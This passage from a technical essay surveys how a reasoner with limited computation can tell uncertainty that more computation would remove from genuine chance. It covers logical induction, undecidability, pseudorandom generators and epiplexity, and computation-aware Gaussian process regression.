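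The price on a particular day is much less informative. An independent sentence's price can end up extremely close to 0 or 1, since its guaranteed distance from either end halves with each extra bit needed to describe the sentence. A price of 0.999 on day one million could belong to a sentence that the axioms prove, refute or leave open. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that an inductor still satisfies the criterion if one changes its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting them all to 0 on day 23.

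A timetable would solve this problem, but no logical inductor can have one. The timetable would be a program that takes any sentence and any margin, and names a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. With such a program, one could run two searches side by side, one for a proof of the sentence and the other for a margin and a price that falls outside it after the named day. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to a value below 1, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. The two searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

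### Why no general test exists

This obstacle applies to every method of telling settled questions from underdetermined ones. Suppose a program could correctly report, for any sentence, whether Peano arithmetic settles it, meaning that it either proves or refutes it. That program could also be used to find out whether a sentence is a theorem. If the report is "not settled", the sentence isn't a theorem. If the report is "settled", one can list all possible proofs in order of length until a proof of the sentence or its negation appears, which is certain to happen.

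So a test for being settled would also decide whether a statement is a theorem, and that would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. If a program stops, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does. If it never stops, there is no such proof, provided that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false about programs. Deciding whether "this program stops" is a theorem would therefore decide whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. Any such tester would give the wrong answer for a program that runs the tester on its own code, then runs forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever".

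A general test for compute-limited ignorance would have to handle mathematical sentences too, so it can't exist either. If a sentence can be proved or refuted, a long enough search will find the proof or refutation and show that the sentence is settled. But no program can list exactly the independent sentences. If one could, running it alongside the search for proofs and refutations would eventually classify every sentence as settled or independent, which no program can do.

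The argument also rules out any computable limit on how long the search must continue. If a program could calculate an upper bound on the length of a sentence's shortest proof, one could settle whether the sentence is provable by checking every proof up to that length. So for any computable formula for this bound, some short theorems have only longer proofs.

No single procedure can get every case right, but tests for narrower classes of question are still possible. For example, anyone can tell from the form of a claim about a particular digit of pi that computation can settle it. Mathematicians have also proved that particular sentences are independent, usually by reasoning from stronger axioms.

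### Asking only about short proofs

A reasoner with limited compute might ask only whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can always answer that by checking every string of up to n symbols, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols and n = 100 there are about 10^170 strings. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how much faster than this a machine could be.

The problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for all of them. A proposed proof is quick to check. Finding one is as hard as any such problem because a quick way of detecting short proofs would also quickly solve the standard NP-complete problem, which is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a given logical formula F true. Peano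 arithmetic can express the claim "some choice makes F true". If such a choice exists, the claim has a fairly short proof, which consists of writing down the choice and working through F. If none exists, the claim has no proof of any length, again provided that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false.

A small change turns this into a result about being settled. Let G be an independent sentence, and consider "some choice makes F true, or G". If a suitable choice exists, this sentence has a short proof. If none exists, the sentence stands or falls with G, so the axioms leave it open. Working out whether a modest amount of further reasoning would settle a sentence is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as any problem whose answers are easy to check. (The length has to be in symbols rather than steps, because one step can contain an enormous formula.)

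No efficient test can determine for every sentence whether it has a short proof, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. This limit is much weaker than undecidability. It concerns the worst cases, and programs already solve many large NP-complete problems that arise in practice.

### What a fallible test can do

A test that can make mistakes can still be useful. For any sentence, one can write a program that searches for a proof or a refutation and stops when it finds one. The sentence is settled exactly when this program stops, and Garrabrant and colleagues have several results about whether programs stop.

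If every sentence in an efficiently listed family is settled, a logical inductor learns to be nearly certain that the searches for a proof or disproof will end, often long before they do. If every sentence in the family is independent, it learns to give almost no probability to the search ending within any limit that a program can calculate, however large. It cannot become certain that the search will never end, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that. Garrabrant and colleagues put these searches in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some programs that do stop after a very long time.

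That category may be good enough for someone deciding whether to keep thinking, because a proof that would take longer than the age of the universe is as useless to them as no proof. We can also score a reasoner's forecasts of whether a search will end within a million steps, since we can run the search and see. There is no such check on a forecast that a sentence will never be settled, unless someone proves the sentence independent.

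When a family mixes settled and independent sentences with no detectable pattern, the inductor's credence that a search will end within the limit approaches the proportion of searches that do. Its credences will then be right on average, though wrong for many individual sentences.

Even that average can mislead. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. In each cluster, one unpredictable digit of pi determines whether the sentences are all true or all false. A good reasoner gives each sentence a credence of 0.5. If the latest cluster has a billion sentences and all of them are true, then nearly all the sentences the reasoner has put at 50% are true, and it looks badly calibrated. After the next cluster, nearly all of them may be false. Anyone who scores forecasts on many variants of one underlying problem faces the same difficulty.

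### From credences to choices

A logical inductor assigns credences but doesn't choose between actions, and it can't direct its effort towards a sentence that matters for a decision. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related standard for choices. In its example, an agent can take either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends computing the digit and then choosing. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that recommends the 0.6 to an agent that cannot compute the digit.

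Their agent faces a long series of decisions. For each one it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

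Suppose each decision is between a new digit of pi and a known sum x that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises x. This promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5. If the agent cannot predict the digits, they pay more on average than these hypotheses promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually reach about 0.5 as well. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. It can do that only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known sum when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

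Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can do this by holding an auction among the hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each gets a small allowance so it can bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

As with logical induction, the agent comes to value a patternless digit and a fair coin equally. But it can learn to treat them differently if it has the option of running a calculation. Suppose the known sum is 0.6, and the agent can buy a calculation for 0.05 before it chooses. For a digit of pi, the calculation reveals the answer, so the agent ends up with 0.95 half the time and 0.55 the other half, an average of 0.75. For a coin toss, the calculation reveals nothing and the agent gets 0.55. An agent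 that meets the two conditions, and whose hypotheses include buying the calculation, would learn from the rewards to buy it for digits and refuse it for coins, without being told which questions a calculation could settle. However, the theory is about maximising the reward in the current round, so it wouldn't lead the agent to run computations that help only later.

### The complaint that the guarantees are asymptotic

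Almost all of these theories' guarantees concern the long run. They do not specify what a reasoner's credence in a particular conjecture should be today, or how many examples it needs before it recognises a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm has an "abysmal runtime" and is not for practical use.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply by comparing logical induction with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope logical induction will prove useful in the same way. In 2016 they left it as an open empirical question whether a version with simple traders and approximate prices would work well in some limited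 field.

Oesterheld and colleagues go further and argue that no theory can tell people how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture. That seems right for a method that must work on every problem, but it is a less convincing reason to give up on finite guarantees altogether. Stuart Russell and his co-workers, for instance, define the best program for a particular machine and a particular range of tasks, and their definition does not depend on long-run performance. Oesterheld and colleagues object that such programs are generally hard to design, which is a practical difficulty rather than an impossibility.

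The analogy with Solomonoff induction is a better defense against the objection that the theory is useless than against the objection that it is uninformative about real systems. Because a logical inductor can have any prices on a finite number of days, no finite record of a system's credences could show whether it satisfies the criterion. Only tests with a stated compute budget can establish whether an actual reasoner can tell that more computation would help.

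## When hidden order looks like chance

Even when its compute budget is stated, a reasoner may still be unable to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Cryptographers write programs whose output is completely determined by a short input but looks like coin tosses to anyone who lacks that input. Someone who sees only part of the output cannot find out, within a realistic compute budget, whether more computation would let them predict the rest.

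### Pseudorandom generators

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The same seed always gives the same output, so all the randomness comes from the seed.

Cryptographers have an exact term for "no efficient test", which is *computational indistinguishability*. A test is a program that reads a string and answers yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers yes to generated strings and to coin tosses. If it answers yes to 50.1% of generated strings and 50.0% of coin-toss strings, its advantage is 0.001. The two sources are indistinguishable if every efficient test has an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the seed length k grows. "Efficient" again means polynomial time, so the running time here is at most a fixed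 power of k. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to unpredictability, meaning that no efficient program that reads the start of the output can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time.

If pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient program can reliably tell from a string whether more computation would settle the rest or the string is due to chance. Such a program could distinguish a generator's output from random strings with a large advantage, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. Unlike the undecidability of whether axioms settle a sentence, this obstacle remains even when a search of known length would give the answer.

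### The assumption behind them

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient program can reverse for more than a negligible share of random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. A proof that one-way functions exist would show that P ≠ NP.

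Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the assumption is equivalent to hidden order being hard to detect. They consider the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a set time. A generated string has a short program, consisting of the generator's code and the seed. A string of coin tosses almost never has one, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. Specifically, one-way functions exist exactly when every efficient method of computing this length fails on at least a small share of strings.

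They also describe a trivial method that always gives the string's own length as the length of its shortest program. This is very nearly right for almost every string, but badly wrong for every output of a generator. A reasoner that attributes everything to chance could likewise score well on random strings without being able to detect any order.

If one-way functions don't exist, efficient programs can find this sort of hidden order. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin's theorem that such programs could take the output of any efficient random process and reconstruct random choices that might have produced it. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) shows that they could also estimate the probabilities of the next bits for most of the data that any such process generates.

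### A 128-bit seed and a million bits

Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into 1,000,000 bits. A reasoner knows the generator's code, has seen the first 1,000 bits of a string, and wants to predict the next bit.

With unlimited computation, the reasoner could run the generator on all 2^128 seeds and discard those that don't reproduce the 1,000 bits. A wrong seed matches by luck with a probability of about 2^−1,000, so almost certainly no wrong seed survives. If one seed is left, it determines the other 999,000 bits, and if none is left, the generator didn't produce the string. The reasoner's uncertainty about the whole string was only ever its uncertainty about the seed, which is 128 bits.

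There are about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would take 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. If there is no shortcut, a reasoner with any realistic budget stays at 0.5 for each new bit and faces what looks like a million bits of chance. (The formal definition describes what happens as seeds get longer, so the absence of a shortcut at 128 bits is a further assumption about the particular generator.)

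The limit applies to language models too, since they predict text one token at a time. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, prove that if one-way functions exist, an efficient program can compress some data as far as is theoretically possible, but every efficient next-token predictor makes excess errors that grow at least in proportion to the length of the data. A simple example is a file that contains the million generated bits followed by the seed. A compression program can read the whole file, keep only the 128-bit seed and regenerate the rest. A next-token predictor has to predict a million bits that look random to it before it reaches the seed. Reasoning before each token wouldn't help unless it took more than polynomial time. If the seed came first, the same predictor could calculate every later bit.

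### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues distinguish between what an observer with limited time can learn from data and what remains unpredictable to that observer. They build on the idea of describing data in two parts. The first is a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second is a code that identifies the actual dataset, using log₂(1/P) bits for a dataset of probability P, so likelier datasets need fewer bits.

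For example, take a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A program that treats the coin as fair needs a million bits to encode the tosses. A slightly longer program that includes the 90% figure needs only about 469,000, so the program and encoded tosses together take up much less space.

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T. Within that limit, the program must be able both to produce samples and to calculate the probability of any given string. For random data X, they choose the program P* that minimises

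|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over X. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". The average number of bits still needed for the data is the *time-bounded entropy*.

Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy. They have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The generator's output gets nearly the same values as the coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that if no efficient test can tell the output from coin tosses with an advantage above ε, the time-bounded entropy of n generated bits is at least n − 2 − nε. For a million bits and an ε of one in a trillion, that minimum is about 999,998 bits. The output's ordinary entropy, which puts no limit on computation, is 128 bits.

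The proof shows that any good model of the generated strings could be used to tell them apart from coin tosses. Suppose a fast program gave generated strings noticeably more than 2^−n, the probability of each string of n coin tosses. Because its probabilities can't add up to more than 1, it could favour only a small share of all strings. Checking whether it favours a given string would therefore separate generated strings from coin tosses, which by assumption no fast test can do. The generator's own code is short and fast, but it isn't a good model because it only produces samples. Calculating the probability of a given string would require finding out which seeds lead to it.

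### Whether computation creates information

In standard information theory, a deterministic calculation can't increase the entropy of its input. It also can't lengthen a string's shortest description by more than about the length of its own program. Yet the generator appears to turn 128 random bits into a million. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a similar puzzle. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters.

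Finzi and colleagues resolve this by pointing out that the standard results assume an observer with unlimited computation. For an observer with limited time, the entropy rises from about 128 bits for the seed to about a million for the output, and they prove that an increase of this size must occur. An unlimited observer gains nothing from the calculation because it could already work out the output from the seed. In chess, a short program could find the best strategy by searching every line of play, given enough time. AlphaZero's network is large because AlphaZero can't run that search.

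Karpowicz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that unlimited reasoning reveals information but never creates it, which sounds like the opposite claim. Karpowicz treats knowledge as a set that reasoning enlarges. For instance, if the set contains "P" and "if P then R", reasoning adds R. Repeating this until nothing new follows gives the set's closure. Karpowicz assumes that sets with the same closure contain the same amount of information. A set and its closure have the same closure, so they contain the same amount of information.

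The proof is valid, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which amounts to deciding not to count consequences as new information. For a reasoner with a finite budget, Karpowicz allows the measured information to rise and attributes the increase to limited access. This fits the generator, whose output contains 128 bits for an unlimited reasoner and about a million for a limited one, so the two papers don't conflict. However, Karpowicz's budget limits the resources used for each inference, rather than for thinking as a whole. The reasoner in this theory can also add conclusions but never withdraw them, whereas a credence can fall as well as rise.

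### Measurements on neural networks

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the network's prediction error at each stage of training exceeds its final error. A network that improves a lot over a long period has absorbed a lot of structure. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. The simpler method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

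One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row and the rule determine the answer completely, so any doubt about it is compute-limited. The results differed greatly between three rules:

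| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Progress in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | quickly reaches its best performance |
| 30 | near the maximum | almost none | none |
| 54 | medium | high | slow and continuing |

Rule 30's output appeared random to the networks, but anyone who knows the rule can work out the answer with 48 × 64 = 3,072 lookups in an eight-entry table. The networks had to learn the rule from examples and predict the final row without writing down the intermediate steps, and the largest had only nine layers. The apparent randomness came from these restrictions, and a slightly different reasoner would not have encountered it.

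Another experiment combined missing evidence with unfinished computation. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, the network's error eventually settled at h bits, which corresponds to the 2^h ways of filling in those cells. No amount of computation could remove those h bits. Training removed the rest of the error, but the computation required grew exponentially with h, as if the network had to try every possibility. The experimenters could separate the two parts of the error because they knew how many cells they had hidden.

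### What happens as the time limit grows

Raising the time limit can never increase the total length of the two-part description, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. Usually the time-bounded entropy falls and the epiplexity rises, as the observer finds structure in what had looked like noise. Using published trends for language models, Finzi and colleagues calculate that when the time limit T is small, epiplexity grows roughly as T^0.19, while the removable part of the time-bounded entropy shrinks as T^−0.07. Increasing T tenfold would then raise epiplexity by about 55% and reduce the removable entropy by about 15%. T includes training time, so these figures don't predict the effect of letting a trained model think for longer.

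Rule 54 was an exception. In a version with 64 steps, some networks predicted the final row directly and others wrote out every fourth row along the way. At low budgets, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose with compute, probably because the networks were learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a certain budget, writing out the rows worked better and the epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the networks had found the simple rule and had enough compute to apply it. Extrapolating the trend from lower budgets would have wrongly predicted a further rise.

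The generator is a more extreme case. Its output looks like a million random bits at every feasible time limit. Once the limit allows searching all the seeds, the time-bounded entropy drops to about 128 bits, and the epiplexity becomes roughly the length of the generator's code. Below that limit, the measurements would be the same as for a real coin.

This is also why time-bounded entropy can't by itself separate compute-limited ignorance from chance. It counts both as unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues found that over 99% of the information in a set of small images was random in this sense, and that web text contained more structure than either the images or records of chess games. But that 99% includes everything their networks couldn't predict within the compute budget, and some of it might be predictable with a larger budget.

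Their experiment with the Lorenz equations, a simple deterministic system that behaves chaotically, has the same ambiguity. A language model had to predict the system's state so far ahead that a small initial error would have grown about ten-trillion-fold. Knowing the starting point to ten bits of precision barely helped, although the model learned which states are common in the long run. If the ten-bit figures were the exact starting point, a sufficiently precise calculation would give the outcome. If someone had rounded them from more precise values, the model would lack the evidence in the missing digits. Its error would look much the same in either case.

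### Knowing where the data came from

The cryptographic argument depends on the reasoner not knowing where the string came from. Suppose the reasoner starts out thinking the 128-bit generator and a fair coin are equally likely sources, then sees 1,000 bits. The table compares this reasoner with others who know more. The last two columns give the spread of later credence for the next bit, which is 0.25 when computation is certain to settle what that bit is.

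| What the reasoner knows | Credence that the next bit is 1 | Spread after a day's computing | Spread after unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 1,000 bits | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.125 |
| They came from a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| They came from the generator | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.25 |
| They came from the generator, and the seed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the reasoner sees only the bits, it can make forecasts that are right on average over many strings, but it can't tell which strings were generated from a seed. One sentence about a string's origin can tell it, even though that sentence doesn't help it predict any of the bits. If the string came from a seed, the reasoner then knows that its ignorance is compute-limited and that a day of computing won't remove it.

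Knowing a pseudorandom generator's code is not enough to predict its output, because the definition of such a generator already allows the tester to have the code. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse once a learner has the simulator's code, since little structure is left to discover. The prices may still be unpredictable, because if the simulator draws its random numbers from a secure generator, the learner also needs the seed.

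Partial knowledge of how a generator's seed was chosen can make the seed much easier to find. The generator's security depends on the seed being random. If a programmer instead uses the program's start time in seconds, a reasoner who knows the year has only about 31.5 million seeds to try. A computer that tests a million a second would get through them in about half a minute.

An ordinary question, such as whether a claim about a digit of pi is true, usually contains some clue to how its answer arises. Most natural data, including web text, also have some regularity that a modest learner can find, whereas the designers of a generator try to remove every trace an efficient test could use. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect that language models will confuse the two kinds of uncertainty in everyday use. It matters more for data of unknown origin, such as an unlabelled file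 that might be encrypted text or sensor noise. In that case, asking whoever supplied the file would probably help more than further computing.

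## Statistical methods that measure the two separately

A reasoner that knows exactly which calculation it has left to do can measure uncertainty from missing evidence separately from uncertainty due to unfinished computation. The clearest case is *Gaussian process regression*, a standard way to estimate an unknown function from scattered measurements, such as the temperature across a country from readings at weather stations. With many readings, the exact calculation is too slow, so users stop it early or use a faster approximation. Their estimates are then uncertain both because the stations have gaps between them and because the users have not fully worked out what the readings imply.

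### Gaussian process regression

Before any measurements, the method gives the function's value at each point a normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets the covariance between the values at any two points. Neighbouring points usually have a high covariance, so a reading at one station narrows down the temperature nearby. After the measurements, the estimate at a new point x is a weighted sum of the readings, and the variance that remains is

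k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here k(x, x) is the variance at x before any measurements, and k(x, X) lists the covariances between x and the measured points X. K is the table of covariances among the measurements, including any noise. Computing its inverse, K⁻¹, takes the most time. That time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long.

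Most approximate methods replace K⁻¹ with something cheaper and then treat the answer as if it were exact. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, proposed a class of methods that keep track of the shortcut. They build an approximation to K⁻¹ step by step, and C_i is the approximation after i steps. The variance they report is then the sum of two parts:

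- a *mathematical* part, k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x), which comes from having finite data;
- a *computational* part, k(x, X) (K⁻¹ − C_i) k(X, x), which comes from having done finite work.

The terms containing K⁻¹ cancel, leaving a combined variance of k(x, x) − k(x, X) C_i k(X, x). Each step lowers this variance or leaves it unchanged, and once the calculation is complete, only the mathematical part remains.

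For example, suppose the target has a prior variance of 1 and a reasoner has two noise-free observations. Each observation has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the target, and the covariance between the two observations is 0.5. Using both reduces the target's variance by 0.48, to 0.52. If the reasoner has processed only the first, it reduces the variance by 0.6², or 0.36, and reports 0.64. Of this, 0.52 comes from limited data, and processing the second observation will remove the other 0.12.

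The 0.12 also measures how far the estimate is likely to move. If the prior mean is zero and the observations are y₁ and y₂, the estimate is 0.6y₁ after the first step and 0.4(y₁ + y₂) after the second, a change of 0.4(y₂ − 0.5y₁). Given y₁ alone, this change has an expected value of zero and a variance of 0.16 × 0.75, or 0.12. The computational part is therefore the counterpart, for a numerical estimate, of the spread of later credence in a yes-or-no claim.

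The order of work matters as well as the amount. A step can process any weighted combination of the observations, not just one at a time. If the first step had used the sum of the two observations, the variance would have fallen to 0.52 immediately, with no computational part left.

Wenger and colleagues also prove that the two parts limit the possible error. Their proof covers every function up to a standard size, using a measure set by the kernel that counts rougher functions as larger. For these functions, the approximate estimate in the example can differ from the exact one by at most the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35, and from the true value by at most the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. Some function reaches each limit, so neither could be tighter.

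### Why the split works here

The method works because the exact answer has a known form, given by n weights, one for each measurement, that solve n linear equations. The kernel implies a suitable prior for these weights. Each step computes the value of one linear combination of them, so Bayes' rule gives an exact update. After n independent steps, the calculation is always complete.

This gets around the problem of logical omniscience. The data and the kernel already determine the weights, so a coherent reasoner would be certain of them, but the method treats them as unknown until it has done the computation. Garber similarly treated "h entails e" as a unit with no internal structure. Wenger and colleagues note that their result is the same as that of an exact reasoner who has seen only the processed combinations of the data, so ordinary probability theory can handle unfinished computation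 as unseen data.

Partway through a calculation, the combined variance takes little compute to obtain, but each part separately requires K⁻¹, which the user did not have enough compute to calculate. In a large problem, the user would know the equivalent of the 0.64 but not how much of it further work would remove. The user can still make a rough judgement, because Wenger and colleagues show that the computational part is large near measurements the method has not yet processed and small in regions with no measurements, where there is little to compute.

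### Experiments and later uses

The 2022 experiments used benchmark datasets with between about 5,000 and 57,000 training examples. The new method used half the computation of a widely used method based on conjugate gradients, an iterative way of solving linear equations. It made identical predictions and scored almost the same on a measure that also evaluates the stated variances. Wenger and colleagues also compared it with SVGP, a popular approximation that summarises the data with a smaller set of "inducing points". When both methods used the same inducing points, and more than a few of them, the new method was more accurate on every dataset. The two methods did not use equal computation, since the new method's running time grew with the square of the number of examples and SVGP's grew much more slowly.

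A later version, described in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu and colleagues, 2024), removed most of this disadvantage. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, and it trained on 1.8 million of them in about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. SVGP took about five hours and was equally accurate. On a dataset of 391,000 road locations, each method took just over two hours, and the typical error was 0.159 for the new method and 0.277 for SVGP.

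SVGP, which doesn't account for its own shortcuts, tended to estimate more measurement noise than the other methods did, and so attributed to chance some variation that the new method could explain. As with time-bounded entropy, structure that a limited learner had failed to find was counted together with real noise. SVGP could also assign almost no uncertainty to the function's value at an inducing point far from any data.

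The new method is guaranteed never to be more confident than the exact calculation, but only when the kernel settings are fixed. In practice, users fit the settings to the data, and Wenger and colleagues had to design a separate training procedure to keep approximation errors from distorting those settings. The method also works only for regression with normally distributed noise, so it does not yet cover yes-or-no questions.

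A forecast of further change also needs to be calibrated. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Hegde, Adil and Cockayne, 2024) found that the most common version of the method, which uses conjugate gradients, overstates its uncertainty, sometimes dramatically. Conjugate gradients are fast because each step depends on the results of earlier steps on the data. The variance formula doesn't account for this dependence, so the estimate is usually much closer to the exact answer than the formula suggests.

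Hegde and colleagues proved that the final variances are calibrated if the procedure for solving the equations is calibrated, and proposed a version whose steps do not depend on the readings. In 1,000 simulations, they stopped each method after five steps and tested whether the true values matched the stated distributions. The conjugate-gradient version failed (p = 0.008) and the new version passed (p = 0.67). The new version also passed on global temperature data with 64,700 training points, where the theory does not guarantee calibration. However, conjugate gradients perform better if there is time for many steps, and the new version has to start again for each new set of target points.

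Engineers can use the computational part of the uncertainty to decide whether a machine needs a faster processor. Cao, Capone and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process*, worked with small quadrotors whose processors may not finish the regression before the next control decision. In one task, a quadrotor carried a bottle of water, and the software had to learn the effects of the sloshing in flight. The controller must determine the states from which it can safely bring the aircraft back to its path. Cao and colleagues show that ignoring computational uncertainty can make this safe region look larger than it is. Including it made the controller more cautious, and the quadrotor followed its path more accurately. Their design procedure ends with a check on whether to upgrade the hardware before deployment. An upgrade would not help if all the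 uncertainty came from limited data.

The wider field is called probabilistic numerics. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes similar methods for integrals and differential equations. These methods start with a prior over the unknown solution and update it as the calculation proceeds. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) extends the approach of Wenger and colleagues from linear equations to functions of a matrix. In each case the user can write down the mathematical problem but doesn't know its solution.

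### Reducible by which resource

A second line of work applies to almost any predictive model, but it measures the effect of computation during training rather than when the model answers. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) divides the gap between a trained model and reality into parts by resource.

They begin by reversing the usual way of scoring a model. Normally the outcomes come from the world and the score is for the model's probabilities. Alamri and colleagues imagine that the outcomes come from the model's probabilities and score the true ones. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the model gives 0.9. If it rained 90% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 would have an expected Brier score of 0.13. If it rained 70% of the time, the same forecast would score 0.21. The difference, −0.08, is the *subjective risk gap*. It is the sum of two terms:

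- *grounding*, the distance between the model and the truth, here (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04;
- the *uncertainty gap*, the model's uncertainty minus the real uncertainty, here 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.3, or −0.12.

A negative uncertainty gap means that the model is overconfident. The overall gap can be zero even when the model is wrong, because its two terms can cancel, so one has to look at both.

Alamri and colleagues then compare the model with two better ones. One is the model that training would have produced from the same data if it had found the best possible fit. The other is the best model of that type for the real world, which unlimited data would identify. The table shows the rain example at each stage, with invented predictions.

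| Resource added | Prediction | Squared distance from the truth | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Enough training computation to fit the data fully | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Unlimited data | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.228 |
| A type of model that can represent the truth | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |

Every resource in this example brings the model closer to the truth, but the first two make it more uncertain. An overconfident model has to become less confident to become more accurate, so a rise or fall in uncertainty is not evidence of whether the model has improved. Extra training computation can even take a model further from the truth, because a model that stops training early sometimes predicts better than one that fits its data as closely as possible.

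The table also shows why it is incomplete to call uncertainty "reducible". No amount of extra data would change the third model's uncertainty, but a more flexible type of model would. Alamri and colleagues argue that one must always ask which resource would reduce the uncertainty.

The experiments used an artificial classification problem with known probabilities. The boundary between the two classes was curved, so a neural network could represent it but a logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, could not. With few examples, the network was overconfident and inaccurate. With more examples, it became both more uncertain and more accurate. The logistic regression stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data it had.

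A second experiment varied the size of the network. Networks with only one or two internal units were also too uncertain, even with 20,000 examples. Widening the network removed the excess uncertainty, which a researcher might have mistaken for randomness in the data because more examples did not reduce it. With only 200 examples, the widest networks were the most confident, but those of intermediate width were closest to the truth.

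Neither experiment varied computation. Alamri and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, so the part of the gap tied to computation was negligible throughout, and they defined it without testing it. Even a test would have measured the effect of unfinished training, missing cases where a fully trained model is unsure of a sum because it has not had time to do it.

### Is epistemic uncertainty the reducible kind?

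Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty.

One can restate the proof's example with two boxes of tickets. Someone tosses a coin once, in secret, and writes the result on every ticket in a red box. Each ticket in a blue box has the result of its own separate toss. A learner may draw as many blue tickets as it likes and must then predict a red one. The blue tickets carry no information about the red ones, so the learner's credence in heads stays at 0.5. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy that knowing the hidden result would remove. Here that is the whole bit, so by this measure all the uncertainty is epistemic. Under the common definition none of it is epistemic,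 because more data of the same kind, here blue tickets, would never reduce it, even though a single red ticket would remove it entirely.

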